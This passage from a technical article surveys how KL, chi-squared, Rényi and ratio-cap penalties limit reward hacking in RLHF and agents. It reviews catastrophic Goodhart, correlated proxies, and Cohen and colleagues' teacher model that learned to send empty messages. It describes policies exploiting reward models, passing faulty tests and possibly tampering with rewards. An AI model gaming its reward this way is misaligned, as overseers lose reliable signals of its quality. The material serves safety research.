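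The expected number of harmful actions is 1 for the quantilizer and 0.1 for the trusted policy, so the tenfold limit still holds as long as the harms add up. The limit fails when harm comes from a combination of decisions. Suppose damage occurs only if a program takes three particular steps in a row, each of which has a 1% probability under the trusted policy. The trusted policy completes the sequence once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 at each step can raise each probability to 10% and complete the sequence once in a thousand attempts. In general, quantilizing m decisions separately allows a likelihood ratio of (1/q)ᵐ for the whole sequence.

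One remedy is to treat the entire sequence as a single action and quantilize that. Best-of-N does this for text when it selects among complete answers, so its cap of N applies to the whole answer and not to each token. The drawback is weaker selection at each step. Suppose a policy picks two random numbers between 0 and 1 and its reward is their sum, which averages 1. Taking the top eighth of each choice separately raises the average to 1.88 but makes some pairs 64 times as likely. Taking the top eighth of all pairs raises the average only to 1.67 but makes no pair more than 8 times as likely.

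The tradeoff becomes severe over long sequences. If each of 100 decisions is quantilized separately, keeping the ratio for the whole sequence within 10 requires a q of about 0.977, which excludes only the worst-scoring 2.3% of options each time.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) studies Markov decision processes (MDPs), models in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The paper assumes that the hidden cost is a penalty attached to individual steps, which rules out harms that depend on an arbitrary pattern of past actions. Under this assumption, the best policy needs to depend only on the current state, and an algorithm can compute it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that answers unrelated questions from a million users. It is much less reasonable for an agent that spends thousands of steps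 on one piece of software, because the finished program can be dangerous even if each change is harmless.

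## Average penalties compared with hard caps

A quantilizer limits the likelihood ratio of every action separately. Developers who train language models from human feedback usually limit an average instead, by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. The penalty takes little compute, but the average can stay low even when the policy makes a few rare actions far more likely.

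### The KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model's score r̂ is the proxy reward. The policy π then learns to maximise

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where π₀ is the trusted policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. TRPO limits the divergence from the latest policy, whereas this penalty measures it from a fixed one, so slow drift becomes expensive.

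The log ratio of a whole text response is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, so a program can estimate the divergence from the probabilities that the two models assign to sampled responses. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) warns that an estimate can be correct on average and still produce a biased gradient. In its experiments, set-ups with unbiased gradients produced better models.

The policy that maximises the penalised reward is

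$$\pi^*(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each increase of β in proxy reward multiplies an action's likelihood ratio by e, about 2.7. In the three-action example, where the harmful action scores 10 and the ordinary one scores 1, the result depends sharply on β.

| β | Harmful action | True value, H = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No change allowed | 0.1% | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.06 |
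| 5 | 0.6% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 7.8% | −0.50 |
| 1 | 87% | −17.3 |

Halving β from 10 to 5 has little effect, but halving it from 2 to 1 makes the harmful action usual rather than occasional. No value of β improves on the trusted policy here, but the 0.1-quantilizer does, with a true value of 1.78.

Some developers adjust the penalty coefficient β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. The penalty then works as a budget for divergence, which makes it easier to compare with other rules.

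### The same budget under three rules

The 0.1-quantilizer gives every action it takes a likelihood ratio of 10. Its chi-squared divergence, which is the average ratio minus one, is therefore 9:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}-1$$

Its KL divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3. We can apply these budgets to three rules and calculate the highest probability each rule allows for the harmful action. The other two actions keep the same proportions to each other as in the trusted policy, because changing them would use some of the budget.

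| Harmful action under the trusted policy | Ratio cap of 10 | Chi-squared budget of 9 | KL budget of 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 43% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.3% | 20% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000001% | 0.009% | 13% |

The first row is the three-action example. The lower rows show that making the action a million times rarer reduces its permitted probability under a KL budget only from 43% to 13%, because the penalty for a rare action grows with the logarithm of the ratio. The permitted probability shrinks with the square root of the original probability under the chi-squared budget, and in proportion to the original probability under the ratio cap.

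These are the maximums each budget permits. A policy that uses its whole budget to maximise the proxy reward may not reach them.

| Budget | Harmful | Good | Ordinary | Average proxy reward | True value, H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap of 10 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 2.08 | 1.78 |
| Chi-squared, 9 | 7% | 74% | 19% | 2.34 | 0.36 |
| KL, 2.3 | 43% | 11% | 46% | 4.97 | −7.90 |

The KL rule spends almost its whole budget on the harmful action, because that action has by far the highest proxy reward.

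An average KL budget tight enough to restrain a rare action also rules out most of the useful change. Guaranteeing that the harmful action stays at or below 1% would require a budget of 0.014. A policy that maximised the proxy within that budget would take the good action only 12% of the time, compared with 99% under the ratio cap. Making the good action ten times as likely uses a lot of KL divergence because the action becomes common.

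### One family of divergences

All three budgets are ln 10 on a common scale, the Rényi divergence of order α:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\frac1{\alpha-1}\log\sum_a\pi(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right)^{\alpha-1}$$

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At order 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), and as α grows without limit it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. For the same budget, orders in between give more protection than the KL divergence but less than a cap on the largest ratio. With a budget of ln 10, order 4 allows the harmful action about 3.2% of the time and order 10 about 1.6%.

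Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive the policy that gets the most proxy reward for a given Rényi budget. When the budget is too small to put everything on the top-scoring actions, the policy is

$$\pi^*(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,\max\bigl(0,\ \hat r(a)-t\bigr)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

where t is a threshold. At order 2, the likelihood ratio rises in a straight line above the threshold, as in inference-time pessimism. As α grows, the exponent approaches zero and the line flattens into the quantilizer's constant ratio. Under KL the ratio rises exponentially with the score, so an error that inflates one score has the most influence there.

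### Catastrophic Goodhart

A KL budget is weakest when the trusted policy's proxy rewards have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the trusted policy.

The construction picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t, while keeping relative probabilities the same on each side of the threshold. Rewards above t are worth at least t, so they add at least about c to the average. If the chance of exceeding t is t⁻² under the trusted policy, then one output in a trillion scores above a million. Raising this chance to 1 in 100,000 adds at least about 10 to the average reward, for a divergence of

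$$10^{-5}\ln\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-12}}+(1-10^{-5})\ln\frac{1-10^{-5}}{1-10^{-12}}\approx0.00015$$

By comparison, if rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL divergence could raise the average by at most 0.017. Higher thresholds further reduce the divergence needed for the gain.

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | Added to the average, at least about | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Largest ratio |
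|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.08 | 100 | 10⁴ |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.00015 | 100 | 10⁷ |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 10 | 0.0000002 | 100 | 10¹⁰ |

The result also holds for language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. The construction raises the probability of all texts that score above t by the same factor, and suitable token probabilities produce exactly that distribution of texts. The average divergence per token is no larger than the divergence for the whole text.

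If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the trusted policy has almost the same average true reward. The average proxy reward can then rise enormously while the average true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including losses, so if harm has a heavy tail, a policy can cause arbitrarily large expected harm at a negligible KL divergence.

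The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing. They are more worried about systems that hold KL near a target. Once a policy has found a way to exploit the reward model, it can raise its average score by making the exploits more extreme or more frequent, or by improving its ordinary answers. When the average is already huge, more extreme exploits raise it most, and letting ordinary answers get worse can leave more of the allowed KL divergence for the exploits.

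The other two limits need weaker assumptions about the tail. Under a chi-squared budget B, the average reward can rise by at most √B times the reward's standard deviation under the trusted policy, so the budget works whenever that standard deviation is finite. The t⁻² tail is the borderline case where the standard deviation is infinite. With a heavier tail, such as t⁻¹·⁵, the chi-squared divergence of the construction also shrinks to zero. A ratio cap's guarantee requires only that the average reward or cost under the trusted policy be finite.

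### Light tails and dependent errors

If the proxy's error is independent of true reward and both have light tails, a KL penalty works much better. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty then increases true reward without limit if that reward has no upper bound, just as raising a selection threshold does.

This result depends heavily on the error being independent of the true reward. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the error averages zero at every level of true reward. The error has standard deviation 2 for outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. A proxy score of 10 could come from a true reward of 10, which is ten standard deviations from the mean, or from a true reward of 1 and an error of 9, which is only four and a half standard deviations for the error. The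 second is far more likely, so almost all top scores come from mediocre outputs. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting true reward as 0, but it is 1, because outputs at the top of the −1 to 1 range need the smallest error. With either value, the true reward no longer rises without limit.

Dependence of this kind could explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that pushing a policy too far against a learned reward model lowers quality as judged by a stronger reward model. If open reward models are light-tailed, and light tails with independent errors prevent this decline, the errors are probably not independent. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a policy optimised for high error may produce features that people actively dislike.

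### Measurements of reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the scores given by two reward models. A small one, based on Pythia 1.4B, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling 7B-alpha's scores were roughly normally distributed for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, but their distribution was ambiguous for random tokens. They also searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. The highest-scoring one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and would gain less than 0.03 in reward.

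These results are reassuring about ordinary text, but 16,000 samples are too few to detect an output that occurs once in a billion. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. A light-tailed score makes a heavy-tailed error in that score less likely but doesn't rule one out.

More recent work reaches a similar conclusion for ordinary prompts but is more concerning under attack. Zhang and colleagues agree that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed, so they created heavy tails by raising the absolute value of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of answers, so a quantilizer would behave exactly as before. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and judged it with a stronger reward model. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its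 starting point, whereas with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 it generally rose and levelled off.

They also trained a policy to produce nonsensical token patterns that a reward model scores abnormally highly. Under the KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than under the Rényi penalties, and a separate reward model's score eventually fell. So a reward model whose scores look light-tailed on normal text can produce heavy-tailed scores once a policy learns to exploit it.

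The comparison overstates the advantage of higher orders. Zhang and colleagues used a coefficient β of 1 for every order, but the Rényi divergence of a given policy never decreases as the order rises. The higher-order penalties were therefore at least as strict, and a larger β might have stabilized the KL runs too. Their theorem limits the reward gain at any order above 1, but it assumes a tail that falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. This covers many heavy tails but excludes power laws such as t⁻².

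### Bounded rewards

A bounded reward has no heavy tail, so bounding it prevents the proxy from growing without limit. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) passes the difference between a response's score and a reference response's score through the sigmoid function:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r-\hat r_{ref})}}$$

The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference. A response 3 points above the reference gets 0.953 and one 10 points above gets 0.99995, so the last 7 points add less than 0.05. The method averages over several reference responses to make the result more stable.

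In the three-action example, with the ordinary action as the reference, the rewards become 0.5, 0.73 and almost 1. At a KL divergence of 2.3, the best policy takes the harmful action 29% of the time instead of 43%, and the good action 55% instead of 11%. This helps, but no bounded reward that keeps the ranking can remove the problem, because the harmful action still has the highest score.

The bound has to apply to each response separately, because if a program bounds only the average reward, a policy can still reach that bound by producing a few responses with enormous scores, with almost no KL divergence.

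Like reward clipping, bounding discards information when the true reward has extreme values. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Bounding is therefore suitable for a reward model's scores of chatbot answers, but not for financial gains and losses.

### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains that a proxy usually seems reasonable to designers because it matches their goal for the behaviour they have seen. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as cars behave like human drivers. But a policy that maximises average speed parks cars on the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely.

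An r-correlated proxy is a reward whose correlation with the true reward is r, where r is greater than zero, over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy. The proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount in situations that the trusted policy rarely reaches.

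Let Δ stand for the new policy's gain in average reward over the trusted policy, and σ for the standard deviation of a reward under the trusted policy. Their main theorem is

$$\frac{\Delta_{true}}{\sigma_{true}}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta_{proxy}}{\sigma_{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proof divides the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. After scaling, the remainder has a variance of 1 − r², and the chi-squared divergence limits how much a change of policy can inflate it. Maximising the right-hand side means maximising

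$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{proxy}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. If the lower bound is above zero, the true reward has certainly improved.

In the three-action example with H = 5, the correlation is 0.24 and λ is 0.40. The best policy under this penalty takes the good action 91% of the time and the harmful one 9%. The theorem guarantees a gain in true value of at least 0.17, and the actual gain is 0.30. The 0.1-quantilizer gains 0.84, because its cap allows less of the harmful action and more of the good one.

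When H exceeds about 9, the correlation becomes negative and the theorem no longer applies, even though only one decision in 1,000 is harmful. Sampling can hide this problem because 37% of 1,000-decision tests contain no harmful action. In those tests, the measured correlation is 1 and the formula sets the penalty to zero. The bound is useful when the proxy's errors are spread over many visible cases rather than concentrated in a few outliers.

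Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a better policy exists but the theorem's lower bound is not above zero for any policy. In these cases, optimising the bound prevents reward hacking but achieves nothing else.

### Penalising states instead of actions

The chi-squared divergence in the theorem compares *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure gives the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. The usual KL penalty compares only the probabilities of actions within each state, and small changes in those probabilities can lead the policy to very different states.

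Suppose a trusted policy for an insulin pump gives independent, normally distributed doses with a mean of 1 unit and a standard deviation of 0.1. A new policy lowers the mean to 0.98. The KL divergence between the two policies is only 0.02 per dose. Over 100 doses, though, the expected shortfall is 2 units, while the trusted policy's total has a standard deviation of 1. For the total, the KL divergence is 2 and the chi-squared divergence is 54. A patient whose health depends on the total would be in a state that the trusted policy seldom produces.

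A cap on the probability ratio for each action can still allow a large change in behaviour over many steps, because the ratios multiply. Laidlaw and colleagues study penalties that increase with the average divergence between action distributions, for a broad class of divergences that includes KL and chi-squared. They prove that for any such penalty, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalised score but lowers the true reward. Their proof uses a policy that doubles its per-step chance of entering a bad state it can't leave.

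A penalty based on occupancy measures is harder to apply because they usually can't be calculated. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the states and actions of the new policy from those of the trusted one. Its output estimates the log ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures for each state and action, and the program subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows exponentially with that estimate. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy.

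### Results on glucose control and other tasks

The glucose task uses an FDA-approved simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs on this and four other tasks, using the best coefficient for each penalty.

| Training | Glucose (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Gridworld | Language model |
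|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 | 6.86 | – |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 | 9.17 | – |
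| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 | 8.54 | – |

On the glucose task, the usual KL penalty prevented the disaster but left the policy slightly worse than the trusted one. Penalising both states and actions recovered most of the possible improvement. Nearly all of that gain came from including states, since switching from KL to chi-squared once they were included added only 1.3. Chi-squared made a large difference only on the gridworld.

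For a chatbot that answers one prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because the state is the prompt, which the policy doesn't choose, and only the response can differ. Chi-squared beat KL by 0.13 in that setting, but the standard deviation across the KL runs was 0.27, so this is weak evidence for replacing KL in ordinary chat training. The glucose results are a better guide for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because those agents influence their later states.

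Two cautions apply to the whole table: Laidlaw and colleagues chose the coefficients using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have, and a penalty can do little when the trusted policy is poor. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) instead corrected the proxy reward on the same four control tasks. Their method collects preferences between runs of the optimised policy and runs of the trusted one, then learns a correction that mainly lowers rewards that were too high. It matched or beat the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties on every task. The preferences were simulated from the true reward, so the gains might be smaller with real people's judgements. Still, where people can compare whole runs, fixing the reward is worth trying before adding a more elaborate penalty.

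### How much the choice of average matters

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, give the clearest reason to prefer chi-squared. Let σₑ be the standard deviation of the proxy's error over the trusted policy's choices. The predicted gain of a new policy can then differ from its true gain by at most

$$\sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

and for any policy there is an error pattern that reaches this limit. Someone who knows only the spread of the errors can't prove a better bound. A similar bound based on the square root of KL requires light-tailed errors. With the proxy and true reward on matching scales, σₑ is the same as Laidlaw and colleagues' λ.

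Their experiments suggest that the advantage is smaller in practice. A simulated robot sampled 256 plans around those of a policy that imitated demonstrations, scored them with a learned reward, and acted on a weighted average. Weights that rise exponentially with the score correspond to a KL penalty, and weights that rise linearly above a threshold correspond to a chi-squared penalty. The two weightings earned similar true reward when they moved the same distance from the original plans, measured by the square root of KL, so the chi-squared weights helped mainly by staying closer to those plans.

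The strength of the penalty mattered more. On a drawer-opening task, the imitating policy earned 898. With a reward learned from 500 simulated comparisons, aggressive selection earned 504 with exponential weights and 480 with chi-squared weights. Bakshi and Bose then estimated the error from 100 ranked pairs of the robot's own plans and used that estimate to set the chi-squared penalty. This version earned 840 and opened the drawer in all 50 runs. It was safe, but on the two arm tasks with simulated comparisons it kept 86% to 94% of the imitating policy's reward, which was no better than not optimising at all.

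Ordinary tests did not reveal these errors. The reward learned from 500 comparisons agreed with 88% of held-out comparisons, but its scores for the robot's own plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true reward. Ranking pairs of those plans revealed the problem, but 100 pairs would usually miss an error on a very rare action. The choice between KL and chi-squared matters more for such actions, but chi-squared is hard to measure when they are involved. In the heavy-tailed example with a threshold of a million, the chi-squared divergence is 100, and all of it comes from outputs that appear once in 100,000 responses. A batch of 1,000 responses has a 99% chance of containing none of them, and the estimate would then be close to zero. A learned discriminator has the same problem, because it can't learn about outputs missing from its training data. A quantilizer that draws its candidates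 from the trusted policy doesn't need this estimate, because its sampling procedure enforces the cap.

### When a KL penalty is enough

The KL penalty is still used because it takes little compute and often works. It needs only the two models' token probabilities, and its estimates vary less on long texts than estimates of the chi-squared divergence, which depend on a product of probability ratios.

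*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared training methods on models of three sizes. Training with a tuned KL penalty raised evaluation scores from 12.8% to 16.9% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 20.6% to 27.6% for the one with 1.5 billion, and from 26.3% to 52.8% for the one with 3 billion. In most cases, training without any such restraint improved scores only modestly. Penalising large gradients instead of KL divergence gave the best results overall. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports that a KL penalty can also stabilise training on data from much older versions of a policy.

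Developers increasingly omit the penalty when a program can check the answers. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) follows recent practice and sets β to zero for rewards from these checks, which are typically 0 or 1. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that removing the penalty can improve results. Omitting it is reasonable if the checker is accurate, because the policy then has little error to exploit. But bounding a reward does not make it accurate, so a policy can still learn to pass a faulty test.

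A KL penalty also allows a policy to concentrate its changes in a few tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Changing the reasoning would add to the penalty at many tokens, while changing only the final answer adds to it at a few. The model can therefore learn to give the same answer regardless of its reasoning. If the answer is a single token whose probability rises from 0.01 to 1, the response's KL divergence is 4.6. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, that is less than 0.005 per token, which looks negligible on a training chart.

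A KL penalty with a tuned β and regular human evaluation is a sensible default for a chatbot whose answers are at worst useless. It is a poor safeguard for an agent that can delete data or move money, because even a modest KL budget allows an action that originally had a one-in-a-billion chance to occur more than a tenth of the time. Such an agent needs a limit on each action, or on each whole sequence when harm builds up over many steps. Teams that keep the KL penalty can at least record the largest log ratio in each batch, which the program has already computed, alongside the average. The largest ratio shows when a response has become 10,000 times as likely, even if the average has barely changed.

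## Choosing the trusted policy and the size of the bound

Under a ratio cap of k, a learned policy can cause harm at up to k times the trusted policy's rate, so the choice of trusted policy matters as much as the size of the cap. That choice is hard because designers usually trust a person but measure departures from a model of that person.

### Trusting a prediction of a person

Designers can't look up the probability that a careful nurse would take each possible action, so they train a model to predict the nurse and limit how far a new policy can depart from that model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that using a model in place of the nurse can remove most of the protection.

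Part of the problem is that KL divergence is asymmetric. Let τ be the nurse's policy, π₀ the model and π the new policy. Training the model makes D(τ‖π₀) small, and a KL penalty keeps D(π‖π₀) small. Designers want D(π‖τ) to be small, but it can be infinite even when the other two divergences are tiny. Suppose the nurse never gives a certain drug and the model puts the chance at 0.005. The divergence from the nurse to the model is only −ln 0.995, or about 0.005, so the model predicts the nurse very well. A new policy identical to the model has zero divergence from it, yet it gives the drug once in 200 cases, which makes D(π‖τ) infinite. A ratio cap has the same problem, because a cap of ten times the model's rate allows the drug in up to 5% of cases, while a cap of ten times the nurse's rate would forbid it.

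That example needs only a small error in the model. The larger claim is that a good predictor will make such errors about exactly the behaviour that designers fear most. It rests on four premises:

1. In a situation unlike any in its training data, a careful predictor can't rule out acts that the person would never perform, so it gives them some probability.
2. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple, in the sense that a short computer program can describe them.
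3. A predictor that prefers simple explanations gives simple behaviour more probability than complicated behaviour.
4. An optimiser can find this behaviour and make it common without using much KL divergence, because the predictor already gave it a significant probability.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every computable way of predicting the data. It gives each one an initial weight of 2 to the power −L, where L is the length of its program in bits, and updates the weights as data arrive.

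Take any program that predicts the nurse well, and add a clause: once event E has happened, do whatever maximises reward. If E has never happened, the original and the altered program have made identical predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. The altered program loses only for its extra length, Δ bits. These describe E, the reward function and the level of reward to aim for, plus a small fixed overhead. The predictor must therefore give reward-maximising behaviour after E a share of at least 2 to the power −Δ. A policy that switches to this behaviour after E has a likelihood ratio of at most 2 to the power Δ on any sequence of actions, so

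$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\le\Delta\ln2$$

Their theorem states a slightly looser bound. If Δ is 20 bits, the share is about one in a million and the divergence is at most 14 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. This divergence does not grow with the number of actions the policy takes afterwards. The policy can also imitate the nurse until E happens and then use all the divergence it is allowed.

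More training data barely help, because there are always simple events that haven't happened yet. One example is the billionth decision, which takes only a few words to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

A ratio cap on the whole sequence restrains such behaviour far better than a KL budget does, but the cap is relative to the model's rate of that behaviour, which may be far above the person's. A budget on total variation distance, the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others, restrains it less than either. In the three-action example, a budget of 0.1 lets the probability of the harmful action rise from 0.001 to 0.101. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation budget only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even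 when the trusted policy is known perfectly.

The theorem may not apply to ordinary neural networks, because no computer can run Solomonoff induction and it isn't clear how closely a trained network shares its bias towards short programs. The theorem also shows only that a bad policy fits within the budget, and training might not find that policy. The first and fourth premises depend much less on the idealisation, and they can be tested.

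### The teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, to write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They then used PPO to train a small network to adjust the teacher's token probabilities. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

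They first tried the usual fixed KL penalty on each token. A weak penalty stopped mattering once the teacher found a high-scoring strategy, and a strong one kept the teacher from learning anything. So they built a network that takes a KL budget for the whole conversation as an input and is designed to stay within it. The budget was either 10 or 20 nats.

A teacher could earn a decent reward by being encouraging, but the trained teachers mostly sent empty messages, and the student model replied with empty messages too. The classifier scores an empty reply as neutral, which is worth 0.5, and many of these short replies fit into 256 tokens. The teacher used most of its allowed divergence from the base model on the first few empty messages. After that, the base model itself predicted more empty messages, so continuing to send them added almost no divergence. With a bound of 20 nats, the teacher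 also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for even more replies.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% to 15.3% | 71.0% to 29.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% to 11.3% | 96.0% to 4.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% to 17.7% | 85.7% to 14.3% |

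A budget of 10 nats lets the trained policy always do something that the base model does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the trained policy is further from real teachers than from the base model that imitates them, as the theory predicts. But this is a guess, because nobody counted how often real teachers do this.

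Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the total budget the same halved the divergence per token, but the share of empty messages stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. A low divergence per token is therefore not reassuring, and people should set a KL budget for the whole conversation.

The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the team discarded because the teacher had learned to earn much less reward. It supports the claim that an optimiser can push a predictor into simple behaviour that people rarely show. It doesn't test the second premise, since silence is simple but, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, not because it maximises reward. For a stronger agent with more available actions, the simple high-reward behaviour might be tampering with the reward itself, and the experiment can't show how likely that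 is.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy measures departures from a more pessimistic model. This model keeps a set of plausible predictors of the person and drops one only when its probability, given the data, is a tiny fraction of the combined probability of the predictors ranked at or above it. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any remaining predictor gives.

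Suppose two predictors of a technician's actions remain. One gives the ordinary, good and harmful actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.10 and 0, and the other gives 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The lower probabilities for the three actions are 0.80, 0.10 and 0, which sum to 0.90. The imitator uses the remaining 0.10 as its probability of asking the technician what to do.

If the correct predictor is still in the set, the pessimistic probability of an action can never exceed the person's own. Writing ν for the pessimistic model, we have

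$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}\le\frac{\pi(a)}{\nu(a)}$$

so any KL budget or ratio cap that holds against ν also holds against the person. An act that the person would never perform has a pessimistic probability of zero, and no policy with a finite divergence from ν can take it. A low enough threshold for dropping predictors keeps the correct one in the set with any desired probability short of certainty. The price of a lower threshold is a larger set, more disagreement and more requests for help.

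Those requests become rarer over time. An earlier theorem by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda shows that the sum of the cubed help probabilities over all time is finite. The imitator could still ask for help often. If the help probability fell as t to the power −0.4, the sum would be finite, but the imitator would make about 6,600 requests in its first million decisions and never stop completely. That rate would suit a system with staff on hand, but not one that has to act within milliseconds.

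The greater obstacle is that the exact method must consider every computable predictor, which is impossible. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation, though they suggest that a collection of separately trained models might be a step towards one. They are reluctant to rely on such a collection where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant explanation of the data. Models trained on the same text by similar methods may well share their mistakes. The method also limits how far the system can surpass the people it learned from. Nobody has built a trusted policy this way, but the method is a good account of what one should provide.

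### Quantilizing a language model

A language model trained on human writing is the obvious trusted policy for a quantilizer. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a blog post by Adam Jermyn, considers prompting such a model to write as a good person trying to accomplish some task, then drawing many answers and returning the best. Jermyn concludes that this adds little. One sample is about as safe and as useful as a random well-meaning person. Choosing the best of more samples finds more capable answers, but they are also less typical, and the model was trusted for its typical answers. A hard enough search for the work of a brilliant biologist might return the model's imitation of a deceptive AI posing as one.

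Jermyn also objects that taking the best of 1,000 answers requires 1,000 times the computation of one answer but provides only about ten bits of selection. The same computation might achieve more if used to train a larger model.

The trade-off runs in the direction the safety objection describes, but it can still be worth making, as it was for the 0.1-quantilizer in the three-action example with H = 20. Whether it is worth making in a real task depends on how often the model produces something dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues' argument puts that frequency in doubt.

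One reply to the post similarly argues that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that aren't built on a generative model, and that an unsafe training distribution is a bigger problem than the safety lost by filtering. It adds that developers could avoid the cost of filtering by training a second model on the filtered answers, though a trained copy only approximates the cap. For hidden harms, the guarantee needs only a finite average harm under the trusted policy. Another reply and Jermyn therefore go too far when they say the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden harm has no upper limit.

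A third reply suggests feeding the model's answers back into its training data, so that what counts as "pretty good" research slowly improves. Jermyn thinks this is a little safer than asking for superhuman work directly, but suspects that a gradual path could still end in a dangerous model. Like every bound measured from the latest policy, this scheme lets small permitted steps add up to a large change.

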